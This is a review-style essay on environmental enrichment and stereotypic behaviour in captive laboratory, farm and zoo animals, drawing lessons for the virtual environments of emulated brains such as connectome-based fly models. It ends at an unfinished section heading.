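# Enrichment and stereotypic behaviour in captive animals as a basis for standards for the virtual environments of emulated minds

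## Captive housing, enrichment and brain emulation: the background

Environmental enrichment is a change to an animal's housing or care that gives it more to do, perceive or control, in the hope of improving its welfare or brain function. Welfare here means how well an individual's life goes for it, above all what it feels. Laboratories, zoos and farms use enrichment because barren housing, which supplies food, water and shelter but little to explore, use or change, harms many animals. Some pace, circle or bite the bars for hours with no obvious goal, which researchers call stereotypic behaviour. The brains of animals in barren housing also become different from those of animals in richer housing.

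Brain emulation is a much younger field, and most of it is still a plan. A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular nervous system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has built one of a mammal. If somebody does, the emulated animal will need surroundings, which will usually be software too. Research on cages is an obvious source of guidance on what those surroundings should contain, though how much of it applies to emulated animals is an open question.

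### Two mouse cages

A conventional laboratory mouse cage is a clear plastic box, roughly the size of a shoebox, with a wire lid. It often contains only absorbent bedding and a constant supply of food pellets and water. *Environmental enrichment for laboratory rats and mice* (Domínguez-Oliva, Hernández-Avalos and colleagues, 2025) states that such cages only marginally meet the animals' needs and describes life in them as monotonous and sedentary. The mouse can eat, drink, sleep, groom itself and walk a short distance, but it never has to search for food, and its surroundings change little from day to day.

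Enriched cages vary more between laboratories. In one experiment that the review describes, mice lived in threes for six weeks in a large cage with running wheels, shelters, tunnels and two pads of pressed cotton to shred into a nest. The comparison mice had a standard cage and one pad. Another team housed its mice singly but gave each a paper house, tissues, nesting material, a length of plastic pipe and aspen sticks to chew. Other laboratories add ladders, ropes and platforms, or scatter seeds and oat flakes in the bedding so the animals have to forage.

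Most of these items support things that mice and rats already do. They gnaw because their front teeth never stop growing, hide because predators hunt them, and spend almost a fifth of their time handling nesting material when they have it. The review also recommends chimes, music and lavender, but it is much less clear how a mouse would use those. For welfare purposes, an environment's richness is the number and variety of things in it that its occupant can perceive and use in ways that matter to it, so a cage could be full of objects and still not be rich.

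### One word, two lines of research

Neuroscientists and animal welfare scientists both write about "enrichment", and they want different things from it.

The neuroscience of enrichment goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who noticed in the 1940s that rats reared as pets learned and solved problems better than rats from standard housing. Researchers in this field use housing as an experimental treatment. They give some animals more stimulation than standard cages offer, then test learning or, as in the classic experiments that followed Hebb, examine brain tissue, without having to assess whether the animals enjoyed the stimulation.

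Welfare scientists describe enrichment in terms of its benefits to the animal. In the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, a standard American manual, the aim of enrichment is to enhance well-being, and stimulation is only the means. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues list the usual goals: a wider range of natural behaviour, fuller use of the enclosure, less abnormal behaviour and a better ability to cope with challenges.

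The two usages can lead scientists to describe the same cage differently. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues report that when experimenters enrich the cages of group-housed male mice, the mice sometimes fight more, behave more anxiously and have higher levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone. A neuroscientist can still call that cage enriched because it offers more stimulation, but a welfare scientist has to say that the enrichment failed.

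An emulation raises both concerns. Because it copies a nervous system, any effect that experience has on nervous systems may change how well the copy works. If the emulation is conscious, its welfare also matters.

### What an emulation is, and what it lives in

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It may write much like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain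 would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices to trace the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, they write a model with those connections and adjust it until its activity resembles the recordings. They can test the model by giving it a simulated body in simulated surroundings. Signals from the surroundings drive the model's sensory neurons, its motor neurons move the body's limbs, and the researchers compare its behaviour with the animal's.

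The simulated body and surroundings together make up the virtual environment. Unless the emulation drives a robot, this is its whole world. Even in the barest cage, a mouse has real muscles, hears the corridor, smells whoever changed the bedding and feels the room cool at night, without anyone having planned it. An emulated mouse can smell something only if a programmer has connected its olfactory neurons to the scene and put an odour there, and it can dig only if the simulated ground gives way. Whoever runs the emulation therefore decides everything it can sense or do, often by not thinking to add something. This is an inference from how such systems work. It holds whether or not the emulation has a mind, but if it has one (an *emulated mind*), its keeper has more power over its life than any zoo or laboratory has over an animal's.

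### How far the field has got

Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of September 2025, whole-brain emulation had made meaningful progress only in small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, simulate its nervous system, body and surroundings in a closed loop and reproduce basic behaviours. Models of the adult fruit fly's brain predict which circuits are involved in feeding and grooming. Models of young zebrafish in simulated bodies reproduce the fish's response to moving scenery. For the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece of brain was one cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, around 0.2 per cent of the brain's volume. Human-scale simulations had been run only to test whether supercomputers could handle the computation.

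Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain would take about a hundred trillion operations a second, which a single top-end graphics chip can deliver, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is several times what such a chip holds. The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle than memory. A connectome does not record how each neuron behaves, and datasets that cover both structure and activity in the same individual are exceptionally rare. Most models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond, and connecting models to interactive environments is not yet standard practice. Their report deliberately leaves out ethics and consciousness.

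### A fly in a sandpit

In March 2026 many people came to believe that Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, had emulated a fly's brain. Eon had announced that it had "uploaded" the brain and had released a video. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the video as showing a virtual fly that wanders around a sandpit looking for banana and occasionally stops to groom. Next to this scene is a shimmering cloud of dots captioned "simultaneous brain emulation".

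Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is an existing model with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections. Each neuron is very simple. It adds up its inputs, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The body, also an existing model, has 87 joints and obeys simulated physics. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When dust settles on the virtual antennae, for example, the software activates the matching touch neurons, and the brain model computes the activity that follows. The software then reads the activity of a small number of descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from brain to body, and turns it into movement. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

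This loop is real but limited. A fly has over a thousand descending neurons, and Eon uses a handful, two of them for steering and one for forward speed. The team set by hand how strongly a given signal affects, for instance, turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. The visual system is included, but the company calls its activity "decorative" because it has little effect on the fly's behaviour.

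The fly mostly cannot learn. Eon writes that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing". Plasticity is the capacity of a brain, or of its emulation, to change its connections and cells with experience. The learning that went into the system, such as the training of the leg controllers, took place before the fly entered the sandpit. Presumably, a fly that has found the banana fifty times will look for it the next time just as it did the first time.

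The effects of enrichment that interest neuroscientists work through plasticity, so a model without plasticity cannot show them. Such a model could hardly tire of its virtual environment either, at least in any way that depends on retaining what has already happened. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on both plasticity and learning, from a fixed network to one that grows and prunes its connections, and from no learning to learning over years. Eon's fly is near the bottom of both scales, and how varied an environment should be starts to matter only for models higher up.

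Other researchers doubted that the simulated fly's brain contributed much to its behaviour. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington, who attached a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. After training by deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward, the simulated fly walked. Lifelike walking is therefore poor evidence that a faithful copy of a fly's brain controls the body. The criticism seems to apply less to grooming and feeding, since Eon triggers those through circuits that earlier experiments had identified in real flies. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

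### The flies that played video games

Better wiring diagrams arrived within months. *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published the connections of an adult fly's entire central nervous system. On 3 September, *Cell* published a map of the male fly's central nervous system. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that this map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The Janelia Research Campus in the United States, which led the work, had unveiled the map in October 2025, but it caught the public's attention with the September release. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked.

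Within days hobbyists were connecting the map to games. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, put it into Minecraft, where game events provided the input and the resulting activity steered a fly that flew, groomed, looked for food and fled. *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese technology article, also reports Smith's disclaimer that this was neither an uploaded fly brain nor a simulation of a fly's consciousness. Jessica Paquette connected the map to Super Mario 64, where Mario ran into walls. According to Webb's *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), there were hundreds of such projects by late September, including a fly that lives on a Mac desktop.

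The software engineer Alex Wormuth, who made the Doom version, explained its design in a post that Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reproduces. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the software translates neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement, in the hope that the model will learn to survive. One person, working for fun, chose a shooting game as an animal model's entire surroundings and decided what injury would do to its brain. There is little reason to think that anything in the model minded, but nothing about the method would stop someone from using it on a model that did.

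The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code where he could find it, and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the demonstrations do not contain a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appears to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, was trained so heavily on one song that it cannot play others, and it makes little use of what it sees. In other projects, the developers put a flexible learning program on top of the connectome or let training alter the connectome itself. Training can then produce the behaviour regardless of the fly's original wiring.

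The underlying problem is that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. A modeller has to guess, borrow or fit these values. Mineault regards a working loop through an intact connectome as still a research problem. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious.

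The technical points strongly support the first half of that verdict. They bear less directly on the second, because even if a model is a poor copy of a fly, ruling out consciousness in it requires some view of what consciousness requires. Still, it is hard to find anyone close to these projects who thinks otherwise. Webb, who had a "nagging feeling of wrongness" on seeing them, also considers the connectome unlikely to be sentient.

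So the emulated flies of 2026 probably cannot fare well or badly. Later models may have what these lack, and we would then need to answer the case for treating an emulated animal like its original. By then somebody will already have chosen its surroundings, quite possibly by using whatever sandpit or game was available. If an emulation could fare well or badly, what would its environment need?

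## Stereotypic behaviour and what it shows about welfare

An animal cannot report what its cage lacks, so its keepers have to infer it from signs. The sign they have used most is stereotypic behaviour, or stereotypy, which is repetitive, hardly varies and has no obvious goal or function. Mason and Latham (2004), in *Can't stop, won't stop*, estimated that over 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals perform it. Stereotypy is a fairly good sign that housing is bad, but a poor guide to which animals in that housing are worst off.

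### What counts as stereotypy

Most of the difficulty with the definition comes from the words "no obvious goal or function".

A bear that spends an hour walking the same eight steps along a fence, swinging its head at the same post and walking back is a clear example of stereotypic behaviour. Pacing in captive carnivores often peaks just before food arrives (Díez-León, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2019, *Neurophysiological correlates of stereotypic behaviour in a model carnivore species*), but it does not bring the food any sooner.

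A cat washing itself also repeats its movements, but this is not stereotypy, because the cat moves from one part of its body to another and ends up clean. If it licked one flank bald, the licking would be abnormal and repetitive but might still fall outside the definition. Jones (2012), in *The Causes and Consequences of Stereotypic Behaviour in the Striped Mouse, Rhabdomys*, puts fur-plucking in a related class, where the animal keeps returning to the same goal and its exact movements matter less. However, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyped behaviors*, count repetitive grooming in one strain of mice as stereotyped.

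A horse that cribs grips a rail with its front teeth, pulls back and gulps air. Cribbing has no obvious function and can wear the teeth down. Eating seems to trigger it, and *Plasma cortisol and faecal cortisol metabolites concentrations in stereotypic and non-stereotypic horses* reports that some researchers think stereotypies may counteract physical discomfort. If cribbing soothes the gut, it does have a function, but researchers still call it a stereotypy.

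Bar-biting in caged mice is harder to classify. Jones cites experiments showing that it develops from attempts to escape, so at first the mouse has a goal, though no chance of reaching it. Researchers deal with this by setting a minimum duration or number of repetitions. In *Effect of Cage-Induced Stereotypies on Measures of Affective State and Recurrent Perseveration*, Novak, Bailoo and colleagues (2016) counted bar-biting as stereotypic after three seconds and back-flips after three in a row. *Stereotypic Behavior in Fattening Bulls* reports a scheme that classes bar-biting in cattle as redirected behaviour, which an animal performs because it lacks a proper object. Laboratories install running wheels as enrichment, yet running in them also fits the definition of stereotypy, as Tatemoto, Broom and Zanella (2022) note in *Changes in Stereotypies*.

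Some writers avoid these puzzles by including the cause in the definition. Tatemoto and colleagues define stereotypies as occurring in individuals whose environment or neural condition compromises their welfare. This makes "stereotypy indicates poor welfare" true by definition, so nobody could find an exception. A purely descriptive definition has vaguer boundaries but allows the claim to be tested.

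### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main causes, and more than one may be at work in the same animal.

The oldest explanation for stereotypic behaviour is frustrated motivation. A hungry sow in a stall starts to search for food, as she would in a field. She never finds the meal that would end the search, so she starts again. Because the stall never changes, she searches the same way each time. Tatemoto and colleagues suggest that bar-biting in sows may begin as an attempt to escape, pressing the drinker as an attempt to control when food comes, and chewing on nothing as a substitute for eating. Jones cites similar work on gerbils, whose stereotypic digging comes from a need for shelter.

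Another explanation is that barren housing damages the brain's control of behaviour. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select what an animal does next. Signals pass from the cortex into the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, and return to the cortex through the thalamus. In this loop, a direct pathway promotes the wanted action and an indirect pathway suppresses the others. If the indirect pathway is underactive, it fails to suppress actions that no longer fit the situation, so an animal that has just turned left at a door turns left there again. Psychologists call this inappropriate repetition *perseveration*.

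Stereotypies can also develop through habit, which requires no brain damage. When an animal repeats an action often enough, the cues that come before it start to control it, instead of its result. People who have moved house sometimes drive to their old address for the same reason. Habits form easily in a cage because the animal meets the same walls and corners in the same order. *Behavioural correlates of the equine stereotypy phenotype* reports evidence that stereotypic horses shift from planned action to habit unusually fast. A change in the brain could also explain this finding, so the two explanations overlap.

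According to the coping explanation, animals repeat the behaviour because it makes them feel better. Mason and Latham distinguish two ways this could happen. The particular behaviour may bring some of its normal benefits, which they call "do-it-yourself enrichment", or repetition itself may be calming, which they call a "mantra effect".

These explanations predict different things, at least in pure cases:

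| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Frustrated motivation | The movement resembles a blocked behaviour, and it stops soon after the animal gets what it was seeking |
| Brain dysfunction | The animal also perseverates in tasks unrelated to its cage, and both problems outlast the bad housing |
| Habit | The animal carries on after the original goal has stopped mattering, but behaves flexibly in unrelated tasks |
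| Coping | Signs of stress fall during a bout, and rise if somebody prevents the behaviour without changing anything else |

If stereotypy helps animals cope, stereotypic animals should have lower levels of stress hormones than others in the same housing, but studies of horses have had conflicting results. Tatemoto and colleagues report that naloxone, which blocks the body's own opioids, interrupts stereotypies in sows, but not long-established ones. They propose that the behaviour may help an animal at first and harm its brain later. If so, brain changes in stereotypic animals could be a result of the behaviour rather than its cause.

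Another test is to prevent the behaviour for a time and see whether it rebounds. If it comes from frustration or helps the animal cope, the urge should build up while the animal cannot act on it, and the behaviour should increase afterwards, whereas a habit should weaken. Burke, Mograbi and Wolmarans (2022) studied deer mice, some of which spend much of the night jumping or running in fixed patterns (*Behavioral restriction, lorazepam, and escitalopram uniquely influence the expression of naturalistic stereotypy*). After the behaviour was restricted for twelve hours a day over 25 days, highly stereotypic mice spent less time on it than before.

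That result counts against a simple build-up of frustration, but it does not show that the behaviour is a habit. Burke and colleagues also consider that these mice may be unusually sensitive to some trigger and get used to it when they cannot respond. A treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder works similarly, by exposing patients to a trigger while they resist the compulsion. Only ten highly stereotypic mice underwent restriction without drugs, so the experiment gives little basis for choosing between these explanations, though it does show how hard they are to separate.

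### Voles that kept turning right

The brain explanation gained support from *Evidence for a relationship between cage stereotypies and behavioural disinhibition* (Garner and Mason, 2002), which tested caged bank voles. *Stuck in a rut* (2002), a press release carried by Innovations Report, describes the simplest demonstration. The voles learned to turn right in a maze for sugar. When the sugar stopped, voles with stereotypies were very bad at learning to stop turning right.

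Voles that bit their bars more also timed their responses poorly, were hyperactive, switched more often between activities and showed signs of a gap between what they knew and what they did. Because all these measures were correlated, Garner and Mason inferred a single fault, a striatum that fails to inhibit unwanted responses. The same kind of fault may underlie stereotypies in people with autism or schizophrenia and in animals given amphetamine.

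This was a correlation, and Julia Goodfellow, who headed the research council that funded the work, warned at the time that the paper did not by itself show that barren cages made voles more persistent. Later studies found the same link in bears, parrots, horses and other animals. Díez-León, Bowman and colleagues (2013) reported in *Environmentally Enriched Male Mink Gain More Copulations than Stereotypic, Barren-Reared Competitors* that researchers had by then found it in all 15 species tested.

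Within species, the evidence is less consistent. Gross, Engel and Richter (2011), in *Cage-induced stereotypies in female ICR CD-1 mice*, found no correlation between stereotypy and perseveration in that strain. Novak and colleagues tested CD-1 and C57BL/6 mice by hiding a chocolate pellet unpredictably on the left or right over 80 trials and checking whether the mice repeated their choices. Stereotypy did not predict the main perseveration score in either strain. C57BL/6 mice that traced fixed routes more also made more runs of identical choices, but those that bit the bars more did not. Jones followed striped mice from youth and found that stereotypic adults were more perseverative than others, but perseveration in juveniles did not predict which of them would become stereotypic, which weakens the claim that perseveration comes first.

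Direct measurements of the brain have not fully supported the claim either. Full support would require a brain change that barren housing causes and that is greatest in the most stereotypic individuals. In a 2019 study, Díez-León and colleagues raised male mink in barren or enriched cages for two years and stained their brains to measure long-term neural activity. Barren housing shifted the balance of activity away from the indirect pathway, as the theory predicts, but the size of the shift did not correlate with how much an individual paced. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in motivation, did correlate with pacing, but housing had not changed it.

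In *Do housing-induced changes in brain activity cause stereotypic behaviours in laboratory mice?*, Kitchenham, MacLellan and Paletta (2024) measured activity in 13 brain regions. Conventional cages reduced activity in the cortex and striatum, but the reduction was unrelated to stereotypy. Deer mice fit the theory better, since their stereotypy covaries with both housing and basal ganglia activity. Still, Zhang and colleagues' claim that stereotypy is one syndrome caused by one kind of circuit failure goes somewhat beyond the evidence. It seems more likely that barren housing affects the brain in several ways and that only some of them cause stereotypy, and only in some species.

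### Mink with poor prospects

If stereotypic animals are less flexible, that should put them at a disadvantage outside their cages. The 2013 mink study is the best evidence that it does.

Díez-León and colleagues raised 16 male mink in plain wire cages with a nest box and another 16 in enriched cages connected to a second compartment, with water to wade in, things to climb and chew, and new toys every month. Each of 32 females could then visit one male of each kind for four hours a day over 21 days, through openings too small for the males. Males from the enriched cages averaged 3.25 copulations and males from the plain cages 1.91, a difference that just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test.

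The males differed in many ways that might have explained this. Those from barren cages were lighter, had smaller spleens, and had more stress hormone and less testosterone in their faeces. They also spent about a third of their active time on stereotypies such as pacing, compared with 2.5 per cent for the enriched males. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, stereotypy was the only one of these differences that significantly predicted how often a male mated.

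Observers saw stereotypy only twice in 504 trials, both times in the same male, so the males were not too busy pacing to mate. Díez-León and colleagues suspect that stereotypic males court in a rigid, repetitive way that puts females off, but they did not record the courtship closely enough to know. Most of the heavy pacers came from barren cages, so the effects of pacing are also hard to separate from the other effects of barren housing. Barren housing did not measurably reduce a male's chance of fathering a litter, but few females gave birth, and in the second year males that mated more often were more likely to become fathers.

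### Bad housing, and the animals in it

Mason and Latham's survey is still the most useful evidence on welfare, which is distinct from mating success. They collected studies comparing stereotypy with other welfare measures and asked two separate questions.

Where data existed, about 68 per cent of the situations that caused or increased stereotypy also reduced welfare. In comparisons of individuals living in the same situation, however, about 60 per cent of accounts linked stereotypy with improved welfare, and only about 20 per cent linked it with reduced welfare.

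These results are compatible. In a hypothetical example, ten sows live in stalls and ten in a field. Six of the stalled sows bite the bars, four lie motionless, and none of the field sows does either. On a ten-point welfare scale, the field sows score 8, the bar-biters 4 and the motionless sows 2. Counting bar-biters correctly identifies the stalls as the worse housing, but anyone who then helped the bar-biters first would neglect the motionless sows, which are worse off.

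The percentages count situations and accounts, so they do not give the probability that a particular animal is suffering, and there are many exceptions in both directions. Later work suggests that some exceptions depend on the form of the behaviour. In a judgement-bias test, an animal learns that one cue means something good and another means something bad, and then meets an ambiguous cue. Animals in a bad mood, like people in one, should expect the worse outcome. Novak and colleagues summarise earlier results in which starlings that back-flipped and capuchin monkeys that twirled their heads were pessimistic, while grizzly bears that paced more were optimistic.

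In one experiment, CD-1 mice that back-flipped more tended to avoid the ambiguous arms of a maze, which the researchers interpreted as pessimism. Mice that bit their cage bars did not. However, only nine mice back-flipped. CD-1 mice in general spent more time in the ambiguous arms nearer the good outcome than in those nearer the bad one, and back-flipping did not measurably change that preference, so the back-flippers may just have preferred places they already knew.

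All this makes fixed thresholds hard to defend. *Stereotypic Behavior in Fattening Bulls* cites a proposal that welfare is compromised once an animal spends more than 10 per cent of its waking life on stereotypies. Mason (1991) explained in *Stereotypies and Suffering* that such rules are of limited use because how much an animal stereotypes depends on how badly it wants something, but also on whether it tends to react to trouble actively or passively and on how easily it falls into routines.

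### Scars and still animals

Stereotypy can also wrongly suggest that an animal's current housing is poor. Bank voles, among other animals, may continue their routines after moving to better housing. In another paper of the same year, *Stereotypies*, Mason describes some stereotypies as the result of a past challenge severe enough to have had traumatic effects on the nervous system, and as largely independent of present conditions. Researchers call this a "scar". A zoo bear that paces in a good enclosure may be doing so because of conditions in its previous one.

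Stereotypic behaviour left over from past housing may still be harmful. Garner and Mason raise the possibility that stereotypic animals experience a distinct kind of distress, which Jones compares to the frustration some people feel when they cannot control their repetitive behaviour. Bad housing early in life may also leave an animal permanently more reactive to stress. A bear that still paces years after leaving a bad enclosure may therefore be content or still suffering from its time there, and its pacing alone is not enough to tell which.

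A bad cage can also produce little stereotypy if the animal was housed well earlier in life. Jones found that striped mice raised with enrichment from weaning were four times less likely than others to become stereotypic, and that the protection lasted after they moved to standard cages. An inspector who looked only for stereotypy would have rated those cages too highly. Stereotypy can also make an improvement look harmful. *Effects of temporary access to environmental enrichment* reports that mice with temporary access to a playpen stereotyped more than mice without it. The playpen may have made the home cage harder to bear, or it may have encouraged the mice to cope more actively.

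Overlooking an animal that does nothing is the more serious error. Some mice in barren cages become motionless instead of stereotypic, which Tatemoto and colleagues describe as a depression-like state. They add that apathetic, unresponsive sows may well be worse off than sows that bite the bars, though neither group has good welfare. Extreme fear can also keep an animal still.

One experiment on cage size is weaker evidence for the same point. *The Effect of Cage Space on Behavior and Reproduction* reports that adult CD-1 mice at one site showed the most stereotypy in the largest cage. The researchers speculate that mice in smaller cages had given up trying to escape. They also acknowledge that the large cage may have left more room for running in circles and made it easier to see.

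### A loop in an emulation

If an emulated mouse began to run the same circuit of its virtual cage hour after hour, any conclusion about its welfare would be an inference from research on animals.

The loop could be a modelling error, in which case it would not show that the cage was barren. Modellers have to estimate the strength of synapses, and if they set the indirect pathway too weak, the emulation might perseverate however good its surroundings were. A model with no plasticity and no randomness could also loop, because the same state and input will always produce the same output.

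Stereotypic behaviour in an emulated animal could be a sign of poor welfare, if the emulation has a mind. A faithful copy of a mouse, in a virtual cage with nowhere to hide and nothing to shred, might develop the same stereotypic behaviour that the original would have developed there.

A software bug could also be a welfare problem. A programmer might mistakenly place a food odour behind a wall with no way through, and a mouse that kept trying to reach the food would be frustrated. Badly set inhibition might leave an emulated mouse unable to stop something it was trying to stop, which is the kind of distress that Garner and Mason worry about in voles.

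Emulations would allow a better test than animals do. The keeper could save the emulation before the loop began and run copies of it in different surroundings. The likely cause would be the model if every copy looped, and the surroundings if only the copies without shelter did. Comparing the copies with the original animal in a matching real cage would also help. The tests could do harm, however, because each looping copy might be another mouse in distress.

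The keeper could also stop the running more quickly by strengthening the inhibitory connections. The emulated mouse would then look calm but still have nowhere to hide. Mason and Latham advise against reducing stereotypies by any means other than tackling the motivation behind them, and this advice seems at least as important when the alternative is to change a few numbers.

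## What enrichment is and how well it works

Keepers usually tackle the motivation behind a stereotypy by giving the animal what it has been missing, or something close to it. Enrichment helps more often than not, but the average benefit is modest. The benefit depends heavily on what keepers add and how early in the animal's life they add it.

### Kinds of enrichment

Researchers usually sort enrichment by what it supplies. Structural enrichment adds or changes features of the enclosure, such as shelves, ropes, tunnels or nest boxes. Food-based enrichment makes the animal search or work for its food instead of finding it in a bowl. Sensory enrichment adds sights, sounds or smells, and social enrichment adds companions. Cognitive enrichment sets a problem, such as a touchscreen game, often with food as the reward. Some researchers also count training, in which a keeper teaches the animal to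 do something on command.

These categories overlap, since a puzzle box full of seeds is both food-based and cognitive. They also describe only what the keeper provides, not whether it benefits the animal. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues report a scale that sorts enrichment by its effects. The lowest level is "pseudo-enrichment", which has no biological benefit. Higher levels meet basic needs, then give pleasure, then build lasting health and resilience. The drawback is that an item has to be tested before anyone can place it on the scale.

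### Why ten objects can add nothing

An enclosure's richness depends only on what matters to its occupant. Ten smooth glass blocks would hardly enrich a mouse's cage, because the mouse could not gnaw them, shred them or get inside them. A handful of paper strips would add much more, because the mouse could build a nest with them. A second handful would add less than the first, because it would mostly repeat what the first provided.

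Mice use some items far more than others, even when they can use all of them. Hobbiesiefken, Mieske and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of different types of enrichment*, filmed 12 female mice with changing sets of items. The mice worked at a puzzle with millet hidden under flaps in 53 per cent of the intervals observed, ran on a disc in about 35 per cent, and used swings and tubes hung from the top of the cage in only 2.5 to 6 per cent. The comparison favours the puzzle, because the researchers watched it just after filling it and the hanging items had less surface to climb on. Still, a score based on the number of items in the cage would have counted a swing and a puzzle equally.

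However, how much animals use the features of an enclosure is an imperfect guide to its richness. Decker, Lavery and Mason (2023) argue in *Don't use it?* that a feature can benefit an animal's welfare even if the animal doesn't actively use it. For instance, a hiding place may reassure an animal that seldom enters it.

People often choose enrichment without any of this evidence. Hobbiesiefken and colleagues complain that the choice rests more on human feelings and convenience than on what the animals want. According to NC3Rs, a British organisation that works to reduce and refine animal experiments, many products reach the market before anyone has checked whether they improve welfare. Unsuitable items may go unused, injure animals or make them fight.

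It seems reasonable to infer that richness would work the same way for an emulated mouse, if it has a mind. A programmer can copy virtual objects with almost no effort, so the number of objects would be an even worse measure of richness there than in a real cage. If the mouse's simulated paws cannot grip the objects and its simulated teeth cannot mark them, the environment is barren no matter how many objects it contains.

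### What the pooled studies found

Swaisgood and Shepherdson (2005) combined the published zoo research in *Scientific approaches to enrichment and stereotypies in zoo animals* and found that enrichment was associated with a statistically significant reduction in stereotypy about 53 per cent of the time.

Enrichment may also have helped in some of the other 47 per cent of cases, because zoo studies often include only a few animals, and a real improvement in three bears can easily fall short of statistical significance. The figure also does not measure how far the behaviour fell, so a bear that paced for five hours instead of six could count the same as one that stopped. Swaisgood and Shepherdson warned that faults in method and reporting severely limited what anyone could conclude. Most of the studies were of large, charismatic species.

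Twenty years later, Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, tried to put different kinds of enrichment on one scale. They found 172 suitable articles, which described 248 enrichment programmes for 55 primate species. For every welfare measure in a programme they gave a score *s* of 1 if it improved significantly, −1 if it worsened significantly and 0 otherwise. The programme's efficacy index is the average of its *n* scores:

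E = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The full formula can weight some measures more heavily than others, but Duncan and Pillay weighted them all equally. Suppose monkeys given a new feeder show less abnormal behaviour and more social contact, are as active as before, and fight more. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 1. Dividing by the number of measures, four, gives 0.25.

The average across all programmes was 0.22. That could mean that 22 measures in a hundred improved and the rest stayed the same, or that 50 improved and 28 got worse. As with the zoo figure, the size of each change does not count. The averages for the main kinds of enrichment were:

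| Kind of enrichment | Mean efficacy index |
|---|---|
| Training | 0.35 |
| Cognitive tasks | 0.31 |
| Feeding | 0.30 |
| Changes to the enclosure | 0.26 |
| Images and video | 0.25 |
| Social changes | 0.21 |
| Smells | 0.11 |
| Objects | 0.09 |
| Sounds | 0.02 |
| Contact with humans, without training | −0.11 |

Training scored highest, but its lead over cognitive tasks, feeding and enclosure changes was not statistically significant. Nobody knows why training helps. The animals may benefit from the learning, the trainer's company or just having something to do. The lowest score is based on only three programmes, two of which had positive scores.

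The difference between feeding or cognitive tasks and objects or sounds is more convincing. Duncan and Pillay suggest that objects, sounds and smells often have little function for a captive primate, and that the animals soon lose interest in them. The animals also could not control the sounds and smells. Even so, the kind of enrichment narrowly predicted the score in a statistical model that accounted for housing conditions, but not in one that accounted for the species' ecology.

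An average can also hide opposite effects. Duncan and Pillay cite a study in which the same feeding devices reduced stereotypy in brown lemurs and increased it in Mona monkeys. Primates that lived alone gained more from enrichment than those in groups (0.30 against 0.18), perhaps because companions had already reduced the grouped animals' stress. Only a tenth of the programmes started in barren housing, while 70 per cent started in housing that already had some enrichment. The average of 0.22 therefore mostly reflects the effect of adding more enrichment to such housing, and is weaker evidence of the difference between a bare cage and a good one.

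Selective publication probably makes the results look better than they are. None of the studies concluded that its enrichment had done harm, although some had scores below zero. Researchers may leave failures unpublished, or interpret mixed results favourably because they want their animals to be better off. Enrichment does sometimes harm animals. Duncan and Pillay found three case reports of primates that swallowed enrichment materials, suffered a blocked or perforated gut, and had to be put down.

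*A systematic review and meta-analysis of physical environmental enrichment* (Unsal, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) covers 34 papers on indoor cattle, mostly about brushes. Twenty-one were trials with a control group, and 12 of those involved calves. Enriched calves and heifers grew faster and ran and jumped more in play. They sucked on each other slightly less, but not significantly so. The review did not pool the results on stereotypy, which conflicted. Growth is only indirect evidence of welfare. Many of the papers also did not make clear whether the people scoring the animals knew which ones had the enrichment.

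Results in laboratory rodents are similar. *Bored at home?*, a systematic review of research on rats and mice, found 23 publications on depressive-like behaviour. This behaviour decreased with enrichment in 15 of them and increased in four.

So enrichment usually helps, across very different species. A keeper can't learn from these reviews how much is enough, because the studies they combine differ in too many ways. An experiment that varies only the amount of enrichment is better suited to that question.

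### Four grades of cage

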